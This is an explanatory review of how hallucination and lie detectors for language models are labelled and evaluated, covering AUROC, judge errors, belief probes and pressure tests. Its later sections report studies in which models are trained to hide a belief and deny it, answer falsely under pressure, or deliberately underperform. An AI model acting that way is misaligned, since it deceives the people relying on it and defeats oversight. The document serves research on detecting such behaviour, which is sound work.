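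The model has to get a fair number of questions right and a fair number wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used 500 TriviaQA questions, and its largest model answered 61% of them correctly. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) left out one combination of model and dataset, Llama 3.1 8B on a set of real Google queries, because over 95% of the answers were wrong. At that error rate, 500 questions would give fewer than 25 correct answers to compare with the errors.

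SimpleQA is hard by design. It includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini only 9%. TriviaQA is a better match for the small open models that have public sparse autoencoders, although Wei and colleagues considered it too easy for the leading models of 2024.

The accepted answers contain errors too. In SimpleQA, a second person had to answer each question independently and agree with the first. Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of the questions that passed to a third person and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. One faulty question asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car had appeared there in two years.

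*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. The largest single cut removed 1,231 questions that shared a source document with others, and another removed 431 that were too similar to another question. Such overlap does little harm when ranking models, but it matters more for a probe, which may be trained on one version of a fact and tested on another.

### Sampling answers and setting refusals aside

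The simplest approach is to take one answer per question, choosing the most probable token at each step. Sampling several answers also shows how consistently the model is right. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) sampled five answers from GPT-4o to each SimpleQA question and had a language model grade them. They kept only questions whose five answers were all right or all wrong, and balanced the two groups.

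Requiring unanimity removes most isolated grading errors, since a single differing grade excludes the question. It does not help if the accepted answer is wrong, because all five grades will then be wrong. It also gives all five answers to a question the same label, which makes the split between training and test data critical. A probe trained on some of a question's answers could label the others from the question alone, so Tillman and Mossing put all the answers to a question on the same side of the split.

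Refusals need a separate rule. SimpleQA grades them as "not attempted". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) excludes them because they are too easy to classify as incorrect. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations.

Counting them can make a useless detector look excellent. In Wei and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Haiku, 5.1% of the answers were correct, 19.6% were incorrect and 75.3% were refusals. If refusals count as hallucinations, they make up 79% of the positive cases. Suppose a feature is active on "I don't know" and on nothing else. It ranks every refusal above every correct answer and ties on all the wrong answers, so its AUROC is

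0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

Without the refusals, its AUROC is 0.5.

Setting refusals aside works only if the grader identifies them properly. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, found that the original grading prompt too readily marked wrong answers as "not attempted". A researcher who discards every answer with that grade would lose some real hallucinations, quite possibly the vaguer ones.

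### What string matching gets wrong

The strictest rule is exact match. The version in *Detection Without Correction* ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires the answer and the reference to be identical. It accepts "Hartford" as the capital of Connecticut but rejects "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, including that sentence. But if the question is which Dutch player scored and the reference is "Wout Weghorst", the looser rule also accepts "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst". SimpleQA's guidelines count that answer as incorrect.

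Lists of alternative names help, but they contain entries that don't belong. A prompt in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* includes the TriviaQA entry for Exile, the band that sang "Kiss You All Over". The accepted names for the band include "Banishment" and "Transported for life", presumably because someone collected names for the word "exile" rather than for the band.

Many studies have used ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has L words, the answer has m and the reference has n, the score is

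F = 2L / (m + n)

and a common rule labels the answer correct if F is at least 0.3. For the six-word sentence about Hartford and the one-word reference, F = 2/7 ≈ 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. It would do the same to any longer sentence containing that one-word answer. Yet if the reference is "October 23, 2018" and the model answers "October 12, 2018", two of the three words match, F is 0.67, and the wrong date passes.

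Because these errors depend on length, they can favour some detectors over others. *The Illusion of Progress* scored the same detectors with labels from ROUGE-L and from GPT-4o mini. On Mistral 7B's answers to Google queries, a detector based on how improbable the answer's words are had an AUROC of 0.85 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the GPT-4o mini labels. Another, based on the spread of the model's internal activations, fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Some scores rose, such as the first detector's on Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers, from 0.73 to 0.79.

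Showing the model five examples of the expected answer format narrowed the gap. For Llama, the second detector's average AUROC differed by 0.13 between the two sets of labels without examples and by 0.03 with them. Asking for short answers is therefore an easy precaution for anyone who has to use string matching.

### What judge models get wrong

A *judge model* is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer right or wrong. It can accept a paraphrase or a full sentence. *The Illusion of Progress* compared GPT-4o mini and ROUGE-L with three human annotators on 200 of Mistral's answers. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered hallucinations. The annotators agreed with 74% of GPT-4o mini's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so both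 are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

Judges also use their own knowledge when they grade. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answer with a wrong name and wrote an answer that matched it. A judge that followed its instructions would accept this answer and reject the one that matched the original reference. On PopQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% with the original references to 71% with randomly chosen names. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it fell from 99% to 50%. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference.

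Larger models were not consistently better at this, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5 was barely affected, however, falling only from 99.7% to 99.3% on PopQA. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer to the question, the drop almost disappeared, which supports their view that it happens because the reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge.

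Most references are correct, so this failure will affect few labels in an ordinary question set. It matters when a reference is wrong or out of date, or when a dataset contains deliberately false facts. The label then depends partly on what the judge knows, so changing the judge can change the label. If the judge overrules the reference, the label may be closer to the facts, but it no longer means what the researcher intended.

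A manual check of the judge should include answers from each grade category. Wei and colleagues read 100 answers that their judge had graded correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not attempted, and disagreed with two of the 300 grades. A simple random sample of GPT-4o's answers would have contained very few graded not attempted, because the model declined only 1% of the questions.

### How wrong labels lower the AUROC

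Suppose that half of the answers are hallucinations, that the true AUROC of a detector is A, and that a share e of the labels in each class is flipped at random. To find the AUROC that a researcher would measure, take one answer labelled as a hallucination and one labelled as correct. There are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − e)². The hallucination then scores higher with probability A.
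- Both labels are wrong, with probability e². The answer labelled as a hallucination then scores higher with probability 1 − A.
- Exactly one label is wrong, with probability 2e(1 − e). Both answers then belong to the same true class, so the chance is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = (1 − e)²A + e²(1 − A) + e(1 − e) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

| Share of labels flipped | True AUROC 1.00 | True AUROC 0.90 | True AUROC 0.70 |
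|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Noise also narrows the gap between detectors. With 10% of labels flipped, true scores of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.82 and 0.78, so it takes more data to tell the two apart. Someone who knows e can solve the equation for A to correct a measured score.

The correction is valid only if the labelling errors are independent of the detector's score. ROUGE-L mislabels mostly long answers, so a detector whose score depends on length will match the wrong labels. Those labels then raise the detector's measured performance, and applying the correction would make the estimate worse.

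### One probe on three kinds of statement

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues tested one type of probe, SAPLMA, on template sentences and then on a model's own answers. They began by repeating Azaria and Mitchell's experiment. For each of five layers in Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b, they trained the probe 20 times, always leaving out the topic they tested it on. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the best layer, average accuracy was 0.83, the same as in the original experiment. Accuracy by topic ranged from 0.70 for chemical elements to 0.92 for cities.

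They then made the false statements harder to reject. For each fact, they inserted every value from the table into the template and used the tested model to compute each sentence's *perplexity*, which is low when the words are probable. If the true sentence was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact, reasoning that the model probably hadn't learned it. Otherwise they drew a false value from those whose sentences had less than 1.1 times the true sentence's perplexity, favouring the most probable. For example, the old false statement gave tantalum's symbol as Cs instead of Ta, and the new one gave it as Tm.

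On these statements, probes trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.74, and probes trained on the new data had 0.77. Accuracy hardly changed for cities, but for animals it fell from 0.79 to 0.58 with the original training data. The 0.58 is a rough estimate because only 116 of the 1,008 animal sentences remained after the selection. Still, the probes kept most of their ability to tell true statements from false ones when both were equally probable, which is evidence against the idea that SAPLMA merely detects improbable text.

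For the last experiment, Servedio and colleagues used Llama 2 7B's own answers to TriviaQA questions. They included ten examples in the prompt to show the model how to answer in a full sentence, and sampled ten answers per question. They discarded very short answers and duplicates, and had GPT-4o mini grade the rest. They kept a question only if between 40% and 60% of its answers were right. One such question produced both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". This left almost 5,000 sentences, half of them true. The questions came from 14 quiz websites, which the researchers used in place of topics.

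| Statements tested | Training data | Accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True-False, wrong values drawn at random | True-False, other topics | 0.83 |
| Wrong values chosen by perplexity | original True-False, other topics | 0.74 |
| Wrong values chosen by perplexity | new statements, other topics | 0.77 |
| The model's own TriviaQA answers | its own answers, other quiz sites | 0.59 |

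Adjusting the cutoff did not help this time. Training on template sentences cannot explain the low score either, because these probes learned from the model's own answers. Random label noise is also an unlikely explanation. It pulls accuracy on balanced data towards 0.5, as it does AUROC, so GPT-4o mini would have had to mislabel about 36% of the answers to lower accuracy from 0.83 to 0.59.

The selection of questions probably explains more. Servedio and colleagues chose questions with mixed results because they assumed that a model can represent whether a fact is true only if it knows something about it, and because each question then supplies both true and false sentences. But this choice also makes it much harder to predict the label from the question alone. In an ordinary set, a detector can do well by separating easy questions from hard ones. Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe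 on the last token of the question, before Mistral 7B began its answer, and it predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.76.

A detector that has perfect information about how often the model gets each question right, and none about the particular answer, shows how much this matters:

| Questions in the set | AUROC of the question-only detector |
|---|---|
| All answers right or all wrong, in equal numbers | 1.00 |
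| One third always right, one third always wrong, one third right half the time | 0.94 |
| All right half the time | 0.50 |

Tillman and Mossing's filter produces the first kind of set, and Servedio and colleagues' filter comes close to producing the last. A detector may score high on the first kind only because it recognises questions the model can't answer. That ability is useful, since it would warn users about many errors, but it differs from telling a right answer to a question from a wrong one. The 0.59 is closer to a measure of the second ability, and it would underestimate the detector's performance in ordinary use, where many questions are plainly easy or hard for the model. Reporting the score of a probe given only the question alongside the full detector's score would separate the two abilities.

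The filter may also collect bad labels. If a model always answers a question correctly but the judge grades it inconsistently, perhaps because the reference answer is ambiguous, the model appears to be right only about half the time and the filter keeps the question. Manual checks should therefore use the filtered data, and Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would benefit from more of them.

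How well a probe detects errors also depends on the token where activations are measured. SAPLMA uses the last token of the sentence. Orgad and colleagues compared this with the *exact answer tokens*, the ones that decide whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. On Mistral 7B's TriviaQA answers, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the end of the exact answer. Researchers could likewise miss an error if they record a sparse autoencoder feature's activation only at the final full stop.

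### Labelling long answers piece by piece

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single label for the whole answer is of little use. One solution is to split the answer into separate claims and check each against outside evidence. This handles errors of every kind, but a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches. Splitting also rewrites the text, which makes it hard to match each label to the original tokens, as a detector that works on token activations requires.

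Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labelled entities, meaning names, dates, places, quantities and citations. They wrote prompts that called for detailed answers on medicine, law, biography and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then copied each entity word for word from the answers and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues treated entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated and discarded any entity they could not find in the original answer.

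An answer can also combine real entities in a false claim, such as giving the wrong year for a real scientist joining a real academy. Claude often marked the whole phrase in such cases. Half of the marked passages had five tokens or fewer, but a tenth had more than about 13. Because "insufficient information" counts as hallucinated, a true but obscure detail can be wrongly labelled as hallucinated.

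The detector gives every token a score, and the highest score within an entity becomes the entity's score. This suits an error like "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes and also *LoRA probes*, which add small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers. They compared these with *semantic entropy*, which samples several continuations, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's answers vary. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

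| Detector | AUROC, long answers | Hallucinations caught at 10% false alarms, long answers | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues used Tillman and Mossing's unanimity filter, so part of those high scores may come from recognising hard questions. Recognising hard questions helps less with long answers, because right and wrong entities occur in the same reply. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered scores by less than 0.05. Short answers are therefore not a full substitute for long ones, though long ones take more work to label.

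Obeso and colleagues also applied each LoRA probe to text that other models had written. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the probe's own model. The probes therefore work about as well on text the model only read as on text it wrote, at least when the text it read came from another language model. This makes it less likely that the difference between reading and writing alone caused the fall to 0.59 in Servedio and colleagues' experiment.

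To check Claude's labels, they had a person search the web and label 50 entities independently. The person agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 71% and 92%. They also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It never labelled an inserted error as supported, so it missed errors only when it failed to mark them as entities.

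These figures are hard to explain by purely random labelling errors. If 16% of the labels were wrong at random, equally often in both classes, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.84, yet the LoRA probe reached 0.90. The labels may be better than the small sample suggests, or Claude and the probe may make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging true but obscure details. Replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 as annotator changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but two models from one company may well make the same mistakes. Scoring the probe directly against a larger set of human labels would show which explanation is right.

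## Why a correct or incorrect label does not show what a model believes

A correct or incorrect label records whether a model's answer matches the facts. Belief depends on what the model represents as true, which the label would not show even if the judge and the reference answers were perfect. A feature that separates correct from incorrect answers is a sign of error, and showing that it has anything to do with belief requires other evidence.

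### Where correctness and belief come apart

Suppose a model has learned from many inaccurate texts that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", the answer is labeled "incorrect" even though it matches what the model represents as true. With a misconception like this, the model's activations may look much as they do when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France.

On other questions a model has no belief about the answer and guesses, as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. Lucky guesses are rare for birthdays but common on yes/no questions, and they are labeled "correct" even though the model did not believe the answer.

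An answer can also contradict what the model represents as true. A model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia might still answer "Sydney" because the user insists on it. Such answers are usually wrong, although a model with a misconception could happen to give the right answer by contradicting it.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and that someone could somehow find out what it believed each time:

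| | Believed | Guessed | Against belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 650 | 50 | 0 | 700 |
| Incorrect answers | 120 | 150 | 30 | 300 |

A perfect detector of answers that the model does not believe flags 50 + 150 + 30 = 230 of them. Of these, 180 are incorrect, so the detector finds 180/300 = 60% of the errors, with a precision of 180/230 = 78%. It misses all 120 misconceptions and flags 50 correct answers, which is 7% of them. For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC is

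0.5 + (share of errors flagged − share of correct answers flagged) / 2 = 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.07) / 2 ≈ 0.76

The feature identifies the model's beliefs without error, but someone who saw only its AUROC of 0.76 might dismiss it as mediocre. A perfect detector of answers that contradict the model's beliefs would score even lower, with an AUROC of 0.55, because it would find only 30 of the 300 errors.

Choosing features by their AUROC can make this problem worse. Suppose another feature flags the same 230 answers and also the 120 misconceptions, because they all concern superstitions. Its AUROC is 0.96, so a search would select it over the first feature, even though it is a poorer guide to what the model believes.

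AUROC also depends on the mix of errors. If 240 of the 300 errors were misconceptions, 30 were guesses and 30 went against what the model believed, the perfect detector of unbelieved answers would find only 20% of the errors, and its AUROC would fall to 0.56. A question set written around popular misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA, could have a mix like this. So a drop in AUROC on a new question set doesn't prove that a feature has stopped working.

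Detectors that use activations may do badly at catching misconceptions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. A model may well recall a misconception the same way it recalls a fact.

### What a probe learns from truth labels

Probes trained on statements instead of answers have the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe learns to predict the label, and that researchers are severely limited in which statements they can use because the labels must be reliable. "France is hexagonal" is too vague to label, and "Caesar invaded Gaul because of his ambition" is too debatable. The remaining statements are mostly about settled facts, and for these, many other properties coincide with truth. The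 probe might instead detect whether a statement is true and easy to check online, whether it is true or appears in textbooks, or whether most people in the West believe it.

A researcher can rule out some of these alternatives by adding new kinds of statements. Widely held misconceptions, for example, separate truth from popularity. But separating truth from what the scientific community accepts would require true statements that scientists reject, and nobody can label those with confidence. If the labels contain textbook errors, a probe for "appears in textbooks" will score higher than a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann cite a statement in the True-False dataset that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true.

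The argument shows that a probe's high score has many possible explanations, but it does not show that any particular probe has found the wrong property. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on LLaMA 30b failed on negated statements, which gives the argument some experimental support. The practical response is to identify the other properties a probe is most likely to have found and build test items where labels based on those properties would differ from labels based on truth.

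*Contrast-Consistent Search*, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement x and its negation, and requires the two outputs, p(x) and p(not x), to add up to 1 and to differ from each other. If a model represents a statement as true, it should represent the negation as false. But other properties satisfy the same condition. For example,

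Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

A probe could be perfectly consistent without measuring truth if it gave the first probability for x and the second for its negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30b, the probes nearly satisfied both requirements but classified only 50% to 57% of the statements correctly.

Even when a probe assigns an accurate probability to a statement, that probability may not be the model's own degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes good predictions by reversing whatever the uncle says, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests accordingly. A probe could likewise turn information in the activations into correct labels that play no part in the model's own processing.

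### Four requirements for a representation of belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later proposed four requirements that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The table pairs them with possible tests for a feature that is active on hallucinated answers.

| Requirement | Meaning | Test for a hallucination feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its readings are mostly right on claims about which the model should have true beliefs | Have the model read right and wrong answers to easy questions, and compute the AUROC |
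| Coherence | Its readings are logically consistent and survive rewording | Compare each claim with a paraphrase, its negation, and an "and" sentence that contains it |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | Fix the feature and the cutoff on one topic, then apply them to others |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing output | Steer the feature during a task that depends on the claim |

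The accuracy test needs easy questions, whereas hallucination datasets need questions that the model often gets wrong. A feature that tracks guessing might distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well when the questions are about obscure birthdays. But the model doesn't have to guess when it is given "The capital of France is Rome", so the feature may not activate. That would be evidence against the feature as a representation of belief, but not against using it to warn of hallucination.

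Coherence is hard for a single JumpReLU feature because its activation can't be negative. A feature that is active on claims the model represents as false is zero both on claims the model represents as true and on claims it represents as neither. A coherent reading would probably need at least two features, one for "true" and one for "false", that swap roles when the claim is negated. If the readings are meant as degrees of belief, they must also behave like probabilities. AUROC can't test this because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.6 gives 0.81 and 0.36, which keeps the ranking but would represent quite different degrees of belief.

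A feature can carry information about truth in every topic and still fail the uniformity test. Suppose it is active on false claims about cities but on true claims about numbers. A researcher could classify both correctly by using a separate rule for each topic, but would not know which rule to use on a third topic. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the available tools, and they mention that sparse autoencoders might change how researchers apply it. For example, a group of features might meet the requirement together if one rule specified which feature to use for any new claim.

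The most demanding test is whether the model uses the representation to make choices. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model learns that it is raining and has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If an experimenter pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then picks the newspaper instead of the umbrella, this is evidence that the model was using the representation, because losing the belief should change the choice in this way. It is stronger evidence than getting a model to label a statement "false", since a feature could promote that word without affecting anything else. Similarly, if steering a hallucination feature only makes the model output "I'm not sure" more often, the feature might control only cautious wording.

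There is no general test for whether a model uses a belief. True beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform someone or deceive them, but they lead to different outputs in each case. An experimenter therefore needs some idea of what the model is trying to do before predicting how its output should change.

### Whether predicting text requires tracking truth

These tests would be pointless if language models could not have beliefs. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured reproduction, but humans came to track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them survive. Representing which claims are true could similarly help a model predict the next word,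 for example when it continues a chemistry textbook.

The reply shows that a model could have beliefs, but not that it is likely to have one in any given case. Training text also contains folklore, propaganda and honest mistakes, and to predict these well a model needs to represent what their writers thought, whether or not it was true. Learning to predict text might therefore produce a representation of what a particular kind of writer accepts, which on encyclopedia-style statements would look exactly like a representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the question is empirical and say that attributing beliefs to models would probably not be very useful if no representation met their requirements.

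### When a probe and an answer disagree

Some early studies found that probes could judge statements more accurately than the models themselves, and some researchers took this to mean that models knew the truth and said something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements in two models of the time, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They obtained each model's own answer from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and trained a linear probe on its last layer to judge whether an answer was correct. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exams) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). The results for GPT-J were:

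| Question set | Accuracy of the model's answers | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of a weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the cases by how confident the model and the probe were. If a model knew the truth but stated a falsehood, the probe should be confidently right where the model is confidently wrong. They called this pattern "deception" but did not claim that the models intended to deceive. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, the model, the probe or both were uncertain. Sometimes the model was confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain, and sometimes each did better on different questions, which explains why averaging the two helped.

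The CREAK result is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. GPT2-XL's own answers were no better than guessing, but Liu and colleagues used only one prompt format, which they suspected suited CREAK poorly. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and CREAK, though not on BoolQ.

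These models are old, so the proportions may not apply to current ones. The method is still useful because it separates confident disagreement from uncertainty, which average accuracy combines. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) continues the debate, and its full title includes the answer "Mostly Not".

### A third label for statements the model has no view on

A probe with only two labels must classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake because the labels reflect human knowledge, which may differ from what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for representing the statement as either true or false. A probe score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or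 that the probe reads the model poorly.

They therefore added a third class, *neither*, for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. Since nobody can list everything a model has learned, they invented cities, drugs, diseases and words that it could hardly have encountered:

| Topic | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
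| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

About half of the statements in each class contain "not", which makes some of the labels debatable. For example, if no drug called Alostat exists, the statement that Alostat is not indicated for anything is arguably true.

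Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL, learns which tokens carry the signal instead of assuming it is at the last one. A linear classifier first finds the most informative tokens in each sentence. The method then keeps those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second classifier on them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one such probe to separate true statements from the rest, another for false ones and a third for "neither", and combined them into three probabilities. They also used *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with one label is a confident verdict, while a larger set indicates uncertainty.

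The tests covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently assigned the invented ones to one of those two classes, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. sAwMIL carried over better from one topic to another. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were also far from exact opposites. The number of dimensions they span, measured on a scale from 1 (exact opposites) to 2, averaged 1.93. A search for truth in SAE features may therefore find separate features for "true" and "false".

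To check whether the models used these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the end of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in". They then measured how much more the shift changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending of the same length. Across the 48 combinations of model and topic, the average effect, in units of the residual variation, was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.16 for the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. A probe from Bürger and colleagues reached 0.41 but performed poorly on other topics. A feature therefore needs separate tests of its influence on the output and its performance on new topics. Changing the next word in a template is also only partial evidence that the model uses a feature, because it provides little evidence about tasks that depend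 on the claim.

The "neither" signal might come from unfamiliar names and have little to do with suspended judgement. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* by adding statements about well-known fiction, such as one that places the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Models have probably seen these names, but the statements are not facts about the real world. The researchers trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from all others, then moved either the invented or the fictional statements into the "true" class and retrained it. The model's activations stayed the same, so any change in the probe's classifications came from the new labels.

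Counting invented statements as true changed up to 40% of the probe's verdicts, with the largest effect on word definitions, while counting fictional statements as true changed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of these representations depends more on familiarity than on linguistic form. Unusual spelling is unlikely to explain the 40%, because the invented names had almost the same distribution of letter pairs as the real ones. But the fictional names had a different distribution, which may have made them easier to separate from the real ones. There were also more invented statements (1,752 about cities, compared with 700 fictional ones), and relabelling more statements would tend to change the probe more.

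In a hallucination study, then, putting unknown items in the "false" class or leaving them out can change what the probe learns, so the study should report this choice with its results. A third label for unknown items addresses only one of the ways truth and belief can differ. The "true" and "false" labels still came from databases of cities, drugs and words, so if a model has a misconception about a real drug, the label reflects the fact and not the model's belief. The guarantee from conformal prediction applies to these same labels.

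### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

Labels for what a model believes have to be based on the model's own answers. A common method is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer falsely, and compare the answers. If they conflict, the second may be a lie. If a model answers "Sydney" both times when asked for the capital of Australia, the method correctly treats the wrong answer as an honest misconception.

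Ren and colleagues ask about each claim three times without pressure and treat the model as having no belief if the answers disagree. Without this check, a model with no belief could appear to lie. Suppose it picks one of two answers at random every time. If it is asked only once without pressure, its answer under pressure will contradict the first answer half the time. Requiring three neutral answers to agree excludes three quarters of these questions, so the share that produce a false "lie" drops from 50% to 12.5%. But half of the questions that pass the check still produce one, and only more repetition or a different kind of question would help.

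In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used this method with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In some settings, a model had to protect a client's reputation. In others, it had a reason to play chess badly or hide what it could do. Some settings included the follow-up "Are you sure?" to test whether the model would repeat its claim.

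The original labels relied on simple signals, such as a changed answer or worse performance under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with access to the full record, about 25% of the labels changed. The share was 46% in a setting that tested whether models judged a message differently when it was presented as their own. Part of the problem was that answers vary at random, so an answer that changed after pressure may have changed by chance. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.75, by the formula for label noise given earlier.

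The revised labels are probably better, but the evidence for them is thin. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because it agreed best overall with one human annotator, who labelled about ten examples in each category. Agreement ranged from 60% to 100%. The judge's instructions also reintroduced correctness, because the judge had to treat a conflict with the task's correct answer as evidence of a lie but excuse honest mistakes. To do both, the judge has to decide whether the model knew its answer was wrong, which is what the label is meant to record.

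A more basic assumption is that the model's belief stays the same between the two questions. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that a model may represent different things as true while playing a company's spokesperson. If so, its answer is not a lie, and a detector trained on the label learns to recognise a change of context. Their detectors, models fine-tuned on half of the lie types, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

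von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied this problem with characters whose views contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They collected 8,916 answers from three models in such roles, had people review them, and tested eight existing probes. Many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This suggests that some probes had been relying on differences between prompts, although a model that takes on a character's beliefs would produce failures too.

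The neutral answer is also only something the model said. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that showing a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they can detect in at least one way. Cooney and colleagues trained models to act on a hidden belief, for example that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They looked for the belief in the model's written reasoning, then checked whether it affected other tasks. In one, the model had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on one base model acted on the hidden belief in 60% of such tasks, and models built on the other did so in 78%. This resembles the test of use, because the belief has to affect tasks that don't ask about it.

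Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one activation probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. How researchers verify a belief can therefore favour one kind of detector.

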